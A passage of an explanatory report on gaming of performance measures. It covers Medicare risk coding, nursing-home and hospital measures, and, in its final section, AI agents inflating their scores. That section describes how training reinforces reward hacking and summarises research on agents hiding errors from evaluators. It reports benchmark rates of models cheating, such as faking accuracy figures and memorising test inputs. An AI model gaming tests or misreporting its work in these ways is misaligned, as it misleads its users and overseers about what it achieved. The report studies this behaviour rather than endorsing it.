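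Medicare's current risk model for private insurers, Version 28 (V28), applies this idea by dropping some diagnoses that insurers report far more often than doctors in traditional Medicare do. For example, it drops angina, a type of chest pain. According to MedPAC, the fifth of contracts with the heaviest coding had reported angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did. V28 determined a third of the risk adjustment in 2024, two-thirds in 2025 and all of it in 2026.

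V28 still counts diabetes as a diagnosis, but Medicare now pays the same amount for it whether or not the patient has complications. Suppose that uncomplicated diabetes adds $1,000 to a person's yearly costs, complicated diabetes adds $2,000, and half of diabetics have complications. With separate prices, an insurer gains $1,000 by reporting a complication that a patient does not have. With a single price of $1,500, it gains nothing by doing so, but it loses $500 on every patient with complications and makes $500 on every patient without them. If more than half of its diabetic members have complications, Medicare underpays it, and it has a reason to avoid such patients.

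*Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year* (Johnson, 2026) compares insurers' 2024 risk scores under the old formula and the new one, V28. The scores were 18 per cent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare under the old formula, and 9 per cent higher under V28. Although V28 counted for only a third of the adjustment that year, Johnson estimates that it reduced payments by $10 billion.

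The reduction was generally larger for insurers that coded more heavily:

| Insurer's coding compared with traditional Medicare, old formula | Change under V28 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More than 10% lower | +0.3 |
| Up to 10% lower | −1.6 |
| Up to 5% higher | −7.9 |
| 5–10% higher | −5.0 |
| 10–15% higher | −5.5 |
| 15–20% higher | −8.5 |
| 20–25% higher | −11.5 |
| More than 25% higher | −23.3 |

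This is much better targeted than a uniform cut could be, but it is not precise. Insurers that had coded up to 5 per cent more heavily than traditional Medicare lost 7.9 points on average, which left them below it. MedPAC also cites three insurers that were between 14.5 and 14.9 per cent above traditional Medicare under the old formula, but 8.6, 0.5 and 11.8 per cent above it under V28. V28 removes particular codes, so an insurer's loss depends on which codes it used, not on how many were false.

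Johnson's comparison applies two formulas to the same records, so it measures how much less Medicare pays for those records, not whether insurers changed the diagnoses they recorded. The diagnoses date from 2023, the year before V28 took effect. MedPAC had expected insurers to begin shifting towards codes that still raise payments under V28, and predicted a difference of only 6.9 points between the formulas in 2024. The actual difference was 8.8 points, so there was little sign of such a shift yet.

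There is one hint that insurers are putting less effort into coding. Under the old formula, the gap between private plans and traditional Medicare grew by about 1.6 points a year from 2019 to 2023, but by only 0.7 points in 2024. The slowdown would be consistent with insurers losing interest in codes that were about to become worthless. However, it is only one year of data, and MedPAC considers the pandemic years before it atypical.

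V28 also leaves much of the problem in place. Johnson looked at the ten conditions that contributed most to the difference between private plans and traditional Medicare. The codes that V28 dropped accounted for 30 per cent of the difference in how often the two recorded these conditions. The other 70 per cent came from codes that still raise payments, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and morbid obesity, and 29 of those codes accounted for 52 per cent of the total difference. Medicare cannot simply drop them all, because heart failure and diabetes are common and expensive, and a formula that ignored them would reward insurers for enrolling healthy people.

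An earlier reform of the same kind suggests the gains may not last. Between 2014 and 2016 Medicare phased in a model that removed other heavily coded diagnoses, and MedPAC estimates that this narrowed the coding gap by about 2.5 points. The gap then grew again. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* uses MedPAC's estimates to show that the part left after Medicare's flat cut rose from 2 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2023.

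Lower payments do not seem to have deprived members of their extra benefits so far. MedPAC reports that insurers adjusted their bids and that the rebates that fund these benefits reached a record level in 2026. Medicare proposed a model based on more recent data for 2027 but decided to keep V28, according to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026).

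### Diagnoses found only by chart review

Medicare can also stop paying for a diagnosis based on its source. Many insurers pay staff to reread members' medical charts for conditions missing from the doctor's claim, then send Medicare a chart review record that adds the diagnosis. Some of these additions are legitimate, since doctors do leave diagnoses out. But several lawsuits allege that insurers use the reviews to add codes and not to check codes they have already sent. A review that can only add diagnoses will raise payments even if every reviewer is honest, because false codes already on file stay there.

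MedPAC found that 9 million of the payment-raising conditions that insurers recorded for 2022 came only from chart reviews, with no other record of a hospital or physician encounter that year to support them. These conditions brought insurers about $24 billion in 2023, or 6 per cent of all payments.

From 2027, Medicare will ignore diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, in which the insurer does not say which visit or service the diagnosis came from. Nearly 58 per cent of contracts submitted such records in 2022, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*. CMS tried to match each of the 88.8 million unlinked records submitted for 2023 to a visit, using the patient, the provider and the date, give or take three days. It found no match for about 85 per cent of them. Medicare had therefore been paying for diagnoses without being able to tell when, or whether, a clinician had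 seen the patient about them. The unmatched diagnoses were not necessarily false, because an insurer may have failed to report the visit.

The proposed rule would have reduced payments by 1.53 per cent, or $7.12 billion, according to JD Supra's *CMS CY 2027 Advance Notice Includes Flat Rate Increase And Modified Methodologies*. The final rule will probably save less, since CMS added an exception for people who switch insurers. Their new insurer may be unable to find the earlier visit at which a doctor diagnosed them. The exception does not cover people who join from traditional Medicare, so insurers could lose payment for some of these members' real illnesses.

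As one commenter pointed out to CMS, an insurer can keep the money under the rule by attaching the same diagnosis to a visit, because linked chart reviews still count. Linking a diagnosis takes some work and gives an auditor a particular visit to check, so the rule should discourage unsupported diagnoses. It would not stop an insurer from attaching a doubtful diagnosis to a real visit. CMS says it wants better data and is not aiming for any particular effect on risk scores. Nobody can measure the effect yet, because insurers have until at least the end of January 2028 to submit data for 2027 payments.

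### Cutting every score, or capping its growth

Medicare has cut private insurers' risk scores by a flat percentage since 2010. The cut was 3.41 per cent until 2013 and about 4.9 per cent in 2014, and it has been about 5.9 per cent since 2018. CMS kept it at that level for 2027. Medicare doesn't have to judge which codes are false, and if the percentage is right, it pays the right amount in total. But because the cut is the same for every insurer, it also takes money from those that did not inflate their codes.

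Suppose insurers A and B cover the same number of equally sick people, whose true average score is 1.00, and Medicare pays $10,000 for a score of 1.00. Insurer A reports accurately, but insurer B inflates its score by 12 per cent. The average reported score is then 1.06, so Medicare has to cut scores by 5.66 per cent to bring the average back to 1.00.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
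| Reported score | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Score after the cut | 0.943 | 1.057 |
| Payment per member | $9,434 | $10,566 |
| Error in payment | −$566 | +$566 |

Medicare's total spending is correct, but A is underpaid because B inflated its scores. The cut also barely changes what either insurer gains by inflating. Raising a score by 0.01 earned $100 per member before the cut and earns $94 after it. If anything, A now has more reason to inflate, since it has to add 6 per cent to its score to receive the correct payment.

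Like Insurer A, about half of the private insurers that MedPAC examined coded too lightly in 2024 to make up for the cut. The gap kept growing after the cut reached its present level, so the cut evidently did not deter heavy coding. MedPAC calculates that Medicare would have needed a cut of 9.3 per cent to offset all the extra coding in 2026, but a cut that size would have taken even more from the insurers that coded lightly.

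MedPAC has described an alternative in which Medicare sorts insurers into tiers by how heavily they code and cuts each tier's scores by a different percentage. In the example, A's scores would not be cut, B's would be cut by 10.7 per cent, and Medicare would pay both correctly. However, Medicare would have to know that B's high scores come from coding. If B's members really were 12 per cent sicker, the cut would underpay an honest insurer by about $1,200 per member. Insurers would also gain by keeping their coding just below the threshold for a higher tier. Several commenters asked for tiers in 2027, but CMS replied that the uniform minimum was sufficient.

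MedPAC prefers to address the sources of the difference in coding before applying any cut. In 2016 it recommended that Medicare use two years of diagnoses instead of one. A doctor in traditional Medicare may record a patient's diabetes one year and forget it the next, whereas an insurer makes sure it is recorded every year. If a diagnosis from either year counted, the insurer would gain less from recording it every year, and honest insurers would lose nothing. The change would mainly correct for more complete coding and do little about false codes. Medicare has not adopted it.

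A cap limits how fast a score can grow. Medicare applies one to accountable care organisations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals in traditional Medicare that keep part of any savings they make. Suppose a cap allows growth of 3 per cent. Organisation A's members become 5 per cent sicker, while organisation B inflates its score by 3 per cent although its members' health has not changed. A is not paid for two of the five percentage points, and B keeps all the extra payment from its inflated score. A cap also leaves in place any inflation already in the starting score. Under a cap, unlike a flat cut, a provider at the limit gains nothing from further false codes.

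MedPAC mentions the cap as one reason to expect less intensive coding in these organisations than in private plans. It also notes that these organisations don't use chart reviews or the home visits that insurers arrange to look for diagnoses, so the difference in coding can't be used to measure the cap's own effect.

### Taking the figure from another record

In January 2026, Medicare began to calculate nursing homes' rates of antipsychotic use from claims as well as the homes' own seven-day assessments. A resident now counts if the assessment shows the drug or a pharmacy filled a prescription for it at any time in the quarter. A home can exempt a resident because of schizophrenia only if both its own assessment and claims support the diagnosis.

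CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) projected that the national rate of antipsychotic use would rise from 14.64 to 16.98 per cent. Connole's *Providers Beware of CMS Changes for Measuring Antipsychotics* (2026) reports that the published average rose from 14.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.7 per cent in January 2026. Recorded use rose by about 15 per cent without any change in how nursing homes treated their residents.

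Some of the increase does not come from correcting false reports. The new measure looks for prescriptions over a whole quarter, so it counts residents who took a drug briefly, even if the home filled in its assessment honestly. It also excludes hospice patients and people with gaps in their insurance coverage, so it covers a slightly different group of residents. CMS has not said how much of the increase came from schizophrenia diagnoses that failed the new check.

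Earlier comparisons give different estimates of how many diagnoses would fail the new check. Chen and Grabowski found no matching claim for about 45 per cent of reported schizophrenia diagnoses in 2018 and 2019. *Refinement of the Nursing Home (NH) Antipsychotic Medication Measures TEP Summary Report* (2023), written for Medicare by the contractor Acumen, puts the figure at only about 10 per cent in 2021. Differences in method could explain much of this gap. Acumen's expert panel objected that Acumen's list of schizophrenia codes included separate conditions, such as delusional disorder, which would make a match easier to find. How strict the check is therefore depends on which codes and years of claims Medicare accepts.

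Using claims also introduces new errors. Provider Magazine's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure* gives the example of a resident with dementia who goes to hospital for an emergency, receives an antipsychotic there, and returns with a prescription. If the pharmacy fills it before the home can cancel it, the resident counts toward the measure for that quarter despite never taking the drug in the home. Members of Acumen's panel had already pointed out that a claim records the purchase of a drug, not its use.

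Medicare also made mistakes. In April 2026 it corrected the measure, which had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide*. In October it corrected another error, which had affected about 2 per cent of residents in the measure, according to the trade association's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure*. Neither error had much effect on ratings.

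These errors seem acceptable because a home cannot improve the new figure simply by editing its own assessments. A home could still ask a cooperative doctor to put schizophrenia on a claim, and Provider Magazine advises homes to work with physicians so that genuine diagnoses appear there. But a false diagnosis would then need a second person's signature on a bill, which carries more legal risk. We don't know whether homes have stopped adding false diagnoses, because the new measure would leave many of them out of the published figure either way.

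Nursing-home staffing is an older example of the same design. Medicare used to rate homes on the staffing they reported for the two weeks before an inspection. In 2018 it switched to daily payroll records. A Kaiser Health News analysis that year found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing by the new method, with an average decrease of 12 per cent.

The home still submits the payroll data, so this is not fully independent evidence. But a false entry has to match wages and timesheets that an auditor can inspect, and paying nurses who do not exist is expensive. Some of the decrease probably came from homes that had truthfully reported extra staff brought in when they expected an inspection. Payroll records also miss unpaid overtime by salaried nurses, so the new figures may be slightly too low. Even so, the old figures clearly overstated staffing on an ordinary day.

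### Widening the category

If a hospital can improve its score by moving patients out of a category, the payer can widen the category to include them. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with pneumonia, 17 of whom are readmitted, and it recodes the 20 sickest under sepsis, including 6 of those readmitted. If the measure counts only patients whose main diagnosis is pneumonia, the hospital's rate drops from 17 per cent to 13.75 per cent (11 out of 80). The rate stays at 17 per cent if the measure also includes sepsis patients who have pneumonia. Risk adjustment would offset part of the hospital's gain under the narrow definition, but only to the extent that the records showed the recoded patients were sicker.

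Medicare widened its pneumonia readmission measure in this way in October 2015, adding aspiration pneumonia and certain sepsis cases. Buxbaum and colleagues found that recoding did not explain the earlier improvement, so hospitals do not seem to have relied on it much, at least for readmissions, and the change had little inflation to remove. Hospitals also still had a financial reason to use a sepsis code, because the change did not affect the higher payment it can bring.

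The wider category is also less precise. Sepsis patients are generally sicker than other pneumonia patients, so a hospital that treats many of them depends more on risk adjustment, and therefore on its own coding, for a fair score. The measure also still excludes severe sepsis, so a hospital that wanted to remove a patient from the count would now have to document organ failure. Organ failure is harder to invent than a different main diagnosis because laboratory results usually show whether it occurred.

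## When one way of gaming was closed, did providers turn to another?

If a payer closes one way of gaming but leaves the reward unchanged, a provider may switch to the next easiest way. If this substitution is common, audits and redesigned measures achieve less than they seem to.

A strong reward does not make substitution inevitable. Suppose that the hospital in the earlier model of effort and inflation has two ways to inflate its record, and that each has its own separate costs. The hospital already uses each one until the next false point costs as much as it earns, so closing one gives it no reason to use the other more. Substitution occurs if the two routes interfere with each other, for instance because the same staff have to do both or because each adds to the risk of an investigation. Let s₁ and s₂ be the inflation through each route, and let the total cost be

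s₁² + s₂² + m × s₁ × s₂,

where *m* measures the interference. With a reward of 8 per point and no interference, the hospital inflates its record by 4 points through each route, and closing one halves the total from 8 to 4. If *m* is 1, it inflates by 2.67 points through each, and closing one raises the other to 4. The total still falls, but only from 5.33 to 4. A hospital that needs to reach a fixed target has a reason to substitute completely, because it has to make up every lost point elsewhere.

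To tell whether providers switched from one way of gaming to another, researchers need a case where the first way was closed for some providers or patients but stayed open for similar ones. If providers switched, the second behavior should increase more where the first was closed. The second behavior must also be gaming, so it would not count if a hospital stopped admitting patients unnecessarily and treated them as outpatients. That is what the payer wanted, even though the patients have moved to another billing category.

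### Insurers and patients who are cheap for their diagnosis

Before 2004, Medicare paid private insurers mainly according to members' age, sex and similar characteristics, which explained about 1 per cent of the variation in people's costs. Insurers had to accept everyone who applied, but they could design their advertising and benefits to attract healthy people. In 2004 Medicare began to phase in a formula with about 70 groups of diagnoses, and this formula explained 11 per cent of the variation. Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*, found that insurers then enrolled people with higher risk scores, but these people cost less than their scores predicted.

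An example from the paper shows why this can be profitable. The population contains equal numbers of three types of people, and insurers can pay to attract the type they want:

| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer, on chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting the person | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment under the old formula | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Insurer's profit, old formula | 2 | 0 | −7 |
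| Payment under the new formula | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Insurer's profit, new formula | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Under the old formula, insurers look for healthy people, and Medicare overpays by 3. Under the new one, they look for cancer patients in remission, and Medicare overpays by 3.5. Insurers earn less than before because these patients are harder to find, yet Medicare loses more. The result depends on how much costs vary among people with the same diagnosis. If the two groups of cancer patients cost 7 and 12, the overpayment under the new formula would be 2.5, less than under the old one.

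Brown and colleagues tested the idea with survey and claims data from 1994 to 2006. They compared people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan with people who stayed. A mover's first risk score comes from diagnoses recorded by doctors in traditional Medicare, so heavier coding by insurers could not produce the result. Before 2004, movers would have scored 0.305 lower than stayers under the new formula. After 2004 that gap narrowed by 0.106, or about a third, but the gap in actual medical costs did not narrow. Movers' costs fell by more than $1,200 a year relative to what their scores predicted.

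The pattern also appears within a single group of diagnoses. The formula set the same payment for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 less a year to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women with these cancers became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. Brown and colleagues suggest that insurers used their own claims data to identify profitable groups and advertised to them, though the researchers could not observe this directly.

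It is less certain that Medicare's losses grew. Using deaths as a proxy for costs, Brown and colleagues estimate that selection raised overpayments by $317 a year per member. But Medicare also raised its payments to insurers for other reasons in those years, which makes total spending hard to compare. The paper's main conclusion is only that overpayments did not fall. For 2007 and 2008, MedPAC found about as much selection as before, but McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse found less. By then Medicare was paying insurers 13 to 14 per cent more than traditional Medicare would have spent, even for an average member, so insurers had less reason to be selective.

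The new formula also let insurers earn more by recording more diagnoses, which had hardly been possible before diagnoses determined the payment. Geruso and Layton later measured how much insurers did this.

### Did hospitals hide patients under observation?

Hospitals had two reasons to keep patients under observation instead of admitting them. They could lose payment for short admissions in an audit, and observation stays did not count toward readmission penalties, either as the first stay or as the return to the hospital.

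Observation stays became more common in these years, which made the readmission figures look better. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, studied about 8.9 million hospital stays. By the official definition, the readmission rate for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia fell by 1.48 percentage points between the period before the law and the period with penalties. When the researchers also counted observation stays, it fell by only 0.66 points. The official rate fell 0.35 points more for these conditions than for conditions without a penalty, but counting observation stays eliminated that difference.

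The penalties may not have caused the shift. If hospitals had been hiding readmissions for the penalised conditions in particular, counting patients who returned under observation should have removed most of the 0.35-point difference. In Sabbatini and colleagues' figures, counting them reduced it only to 0.31 points. The difference disappeared when they also included patients whose first stay was under observation. For conditions without a penalty, the share of first stays under observation had grown from 14.1 to 21.3 per cent. Hospitals were probably moving their milder cases to observation, which would leave sicker patients among those they still admitted and keep the official readmission rate for these conditions high.

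Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, examined about 7.2 million stays. The share classed as observation rose from 2.2 to 4.0 per cent for the penalised conditions, and from 4.2 to 5.8 per cent for other conditions that hospitals usually treat by admission. After the penalties began, the share grew 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the penalised conditions. Wright and colleagues consider this difference too small to matter, although it would add up to about half a percentage point over two years. They found no sign that penalised hospitals responded differently from others.

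Zuckerman and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, also found no link within hospitals between changes in observation stays and changes in readmissions. Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016) disputed the conclusion in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a letter to the same journal, noting that readmissions had fallen by 3.7 points while observation stays had risen by 2.1. If every additional observation stay had replaced a readmission, substitution would explain over half of the fall. Comparing hospitals could miss this substitution if they all did it equally. Wright and colleagues' comparison of conditions would still detect it, unless hospitals also did it equally for every condition.

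Hiding readmissions by classifying them as observation stays would also usually lose money. According to Wright and colleagues, classifying a stay as observation can cut the payment by more than 75 per cent, whereas the average readmission penalty in 2018 was $217,000, or 0.64 per cent of a hospital's Medicare revenue from patients. Audits put far more money at risk than readmission penalties. Recovery auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal 2013, while readmission penalties came to $521 million in fiscal 2022.

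The 30-day limit on readmissions allows a more precise test, because a return on day 29 counts against the hospital and one on day 31 does not, though the patients' conditions are likely to be similar. Wright and colleagues cite a study of heart failure patients in which hospitals without a penalty used observation significantly more just before the limit than just after it. Audits and better medicine do not easily explain this difference, since their effects should not depend on the day. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, which uses the same kind of comparison, warns that some hospitals may shift patients more than others. Some hospitals probably did hide readmissions, but too few to explain the national growth in observation.

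Audits are a more likely cause of that growth, since Shi found that a higher risk of audit moved some patients from admission to observation, as Medicare had intended. More worryingly, the two-midnight rule also gave hospitals a reason to keep patients past a second midnight. Shi explains in an appendix that policymakers had considered paying less for short stays, but feared that hospitals would extend them. Shi could not observe the length of the whole visit, but patients who arrived after midnight did not have more charges, diagnoses or procedures once the rule took effect, which suggests that hospitals did not prolong their stays.

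The growing use of observation stays distorts the measures even if nobody intends it to. Wright and colleagues report that about 23 per cent of hospital stays within 30 days of an earlier one do not count as readmissions, because one of the two stays was under observation. *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations* describes a study by Figueroa and colleagues in which a fall in avoidable admissions came largely from a shift to observation stays. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, a commentary on Wright's study, attributes the problem to hospitals using observation as Medicare's rules tell them to. On this view, Medicare should count observation stays whatever the hospitals' motives.

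### A simulated hospital with five responses

Field studies tend to look at one alternative way of gaming at a time. Medi-Sim, a simulator that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, tracks several at once. Its hospital teams can report a more expensive diagnosis group, select easier patients, delay costly ones, change how much effort they put into treatment, or change how they triage patients, including who gets a scarce bed.

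Teams can profit from the gap between a patient's true complexity and the coded complexity that sets the payment. For each code that a team might report, the simulator calculates

attractiveness = value of the extra payment − expected audit penalty − ethical cost of exaggerating,

and the team tends to choose the most attractive code. More frequent audits therefore reduce upcoding by construction. What happens to the other four responses is less obvious, because all five affect the same team's profit, patients and workload.

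In one experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the audit probability from 0 to 0.5 for teams that gave equal weight to profit and quality. The upcoding rate fell from 0.636 to 0.001, but selection of easy patients, measured by how much more often teams rejected complex patients than simple ones, more than doubled. A payer that checked only the codes would have missed this increase.

Another experiment increased the bonuses that teams compete for. A team's score rises with its patients' health but falls with waiting, rejections and costs, so treating complex patients well can lower it. The correlation between measured score and true health went from −0.447 with no bonus to −0.839 with the largest bonus pool, where teams with higher scores tended to have worse health results. Average health varied only between 0.95 and 1.02 across the simulator's main range of incentives, so patients did not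 become much sicker, and the correlation may reflect quite small differences between teams.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model revise the hospital's rules repeatedly, and kept the versions that did well on funds and reputation without too much unsafe or distorted behaviour. In new simulations, the best version reduced the upcoding rate from 0.758 under a profit-seeking rule to zero, cut the rejection rate from 0.068 to 0.033, and kept about three-quarters of the funds. So, at least in the simulator, upcoding could be stopped without turning more patients away.

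That result is less useful to a payer than it appears, because the search could also edit the formula teams use to choose codes. The winning version subtracts 100 points from any code that exaggerates a patient's complexity by more than 0.20, which in effect programs the teams not to upcode. A real payer can change what a hospital earns but not its preferences. One of the rules the researchers supplied at the start had already eliminated upcoding, with a rejection rate of 0.058, so the search mainly reduced rejections. When the search started from a single neutral rule, it did not find a comparable one.

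All the patients in the simulation are synthetic, and the teams follow fixed formulas. Wang and colleagues checked the simulator against nine known patterns from health care research, but only for the direction of each effect. One of those patterns was that audits move gaming elsewhere, so the simulation is not independent evidence that real hospitals respond this way.

### How often substitution appears in the field

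Wang and colleagues write that three decades of health care reform show providers switching to another form of gaming when one is closed, but most of the studies they cite don't show this. Dafny examined a change that made recording complications more profitable, and the research on English waiting times examined new targets. Both found that providers respond to incentives, but neither examined whether providers switched to another form of gaming after a payer closed one.

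Only Brown and colleagues provide good evidence of large-scale substitution, and their evidence is about which patients insurers enrolled, not false codes. The 30-day comparison suggests that some hospitals used observation to avoid counting readmissions, but the national data show little of this. Shi looked for false arrival times and prolonged stays and found neither. MedPAC expected insurers to shift towards codes that still paid under V28, but saw little sign of it in the first year. Nursing homes used more anticonvulsants as their use of antipsychotics fell. This may be substitution, but the timing alone cannot establish it.

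It is therefore reasonable to look for a switch to another way of gaming after closing one, but the field evidence does not justify assuming that the switch will cancel the gain. Switching may be more common than these studies suggest, because researchers can detect it only if they can measure the new way of gaming. Brown and colleagues could detect it because they had each person's medical costs from before the move to a private plan. Medicare did not collect those costs from the insurers.

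## Do AI agents inflate what their grader sees?

Researchers have found that AI agents inflate their scores in anywhere from none to more than half of their attempts, depending on the model and the task. Researchers can measure this more directly than gaming by hospitals because they can log every command an agent runs and work out the correct answer themselves, so they can often compare the score with what the agent did.

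### How a score shapes an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from scored attempts called rollouts. In a coding task, a rollout might include reading files, editing a program and running it. The training algorithm uses only the grader's score, so a rollout that passes the tests without doing the work has the same effect as one that does it.

Suppose that honest attempts at a hard task pass 20 per cent of the time, that a certain trick always passes, and that the model starts by trying the trick in 5 per cent of its rollouts. If each round of training made the model copy the mix of rollouts that had just passed, and its honest skill never improved, the trick would soon take over:

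| Rounds of training | Rollouts that use the trick | Recorded pass rate | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 1 | 21% | 37% | 16% |
| 2 | 57% | 65% | 9% |
| 3 | 87% | 89% | 3% |

Real training changes a model more gradually. It also improves honest attempts, and if these eventually pass almost every time, the trick has little advantage. And training cannot reinforce a trick that the model never tries.

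### Evaluators who see only part of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the graders are people who compare pairs of attempts, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when these evaluators see only part of each attempt and have to guess the rest.

Let J be the true average value of an agent's attempts, and J_obs the average value that evaluators would estimate from what they see. For any single attempt, evaluators may overestimate its value, underestimate it or get it right. Lang and colleagues define two faults that an agent can have compared with a reference agent:

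- **Deceptive inflation:** evaluators overestimate the agent's work by more on average, and J_obs is higher.
- **Overjustification:** evaluators underestimate the agent's work by less on average, but J is lower. The agent gives up real value to make a good impression.

Their theorem compares two agents. Agent A is the best possible agent by the evaluators' estimates but not in truth, and agent B is the best possible in truth but not by the estimates. The theorem guarantees that A shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with B. It assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluators. The proof is short. For any agent,

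J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation.

A has a higher J_obs than B and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger for A. Either evaluators overestimate A more than B, which is deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

With unlimited comparisons from evaluators who fit the paper's model of human choice, ordinary training would optimize for an agent like A. The theorem does not give the size of the distortion. The evaluators do not know how the agent usually behaves. If they knew exactly how often it hid its failures, they could correctly discount its apparent successes, much as a payer can correct its prices once it knows the total overpayment.

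In one of the paper's examples, an agent that can hide error messages installs software, and evaluators read only a log. Suppose, with invented values, that installation works half the time and that a success is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user can't tell what went wrong. The agent averages 2.5 points if it shows errors and 2 if it hides them. But when the log shows neither success nor an error, evaluators can't tell a hidden failure from an installation the agent never tried, which is worth 0. If they think there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, they value that log at −0.6, and an agent that hides errors seems to them to average 4.7. Training would favour hiding errors unless evaluators put that chance above five in six.

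Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on an example of this kind, and the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the theory predicted. In another example, evaluators were too suspicious of silence, so the agent learned to print a long log that the user did not want. A physician makes a similar mistake by writing notes for the payer when a patient needs attention.

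### Rates of cheating in tests and in use

Most published rates of cheating come from tests of finished models. A model receives no reward for its score in such a test, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, takes cheating in its tests as a sign that the model learned to cheat during training. That inference is reasonable, but the tests only measure how often the model cheats.

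In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data and tracing faults through logs. Each task had an honest solution but also shortcuts of the kind that ordinary tests leave open. Software recorded every command, and fixed rules flagged six kinds of exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and confirmed 47 as exploits. The exploit rate ranged from 0 per cent for two of Anthropic's Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Agents most often faked or skipped an earlier step. One agent made up accuracy figures for a model it had never trained.

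All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the jobs, which had the same shortcuts but took a median of 23 tool calls to solve honestly instead of 12. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0 to 1.2 per cent, an increase too small to be reliable by itself, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. This fits the earlier model of effort and inflation, in which inflation's share of the recorded gain rises when honest improvement becomes harder. Cheating also rose sharply in chains of five steps, where agents first had to produce something they could not check for themselves.

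Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured gaming with hidden tests in *SpecBench*. They asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from about 1,500 lines of code to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The "reward hacking gap" is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

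Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. But the gap also includes honest failures. An agent that tries to build a kernel but leaves bugs in it may pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones. The study that linked two-thirds of the growth in the most intensive hospital discharges to upcoding had the same weakness, because it treated all unexplained growth as possible gaming. SpecBench's gap is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than that agents set out to game them.

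How often an AI agent cheats can depend as much on the design of the task as on the model. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in every run on one AI research task. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks as on the software tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program. Misunderstanding what the user wanted does not explain all of the cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, although it paid people for good scores. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

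*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that METR found higher rates of cheating in 2026. The overview was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had run on its main set of software tasks. The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

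*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much cheating inflates a score. In a test of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, the average recorded pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but the models solved only 26.1 per cent of the tasks without cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for 37 per cent of the passes. Health care researchers can rarely make this calculation, because they would need to know the true condition of every patient.

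Cybersecurity tasks may encourage cheating, since they ask the model to break into systems. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it examined tried to cheat on such tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

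The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, as an average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the full range:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
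| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with openly published weights | 16.6–44.1% |
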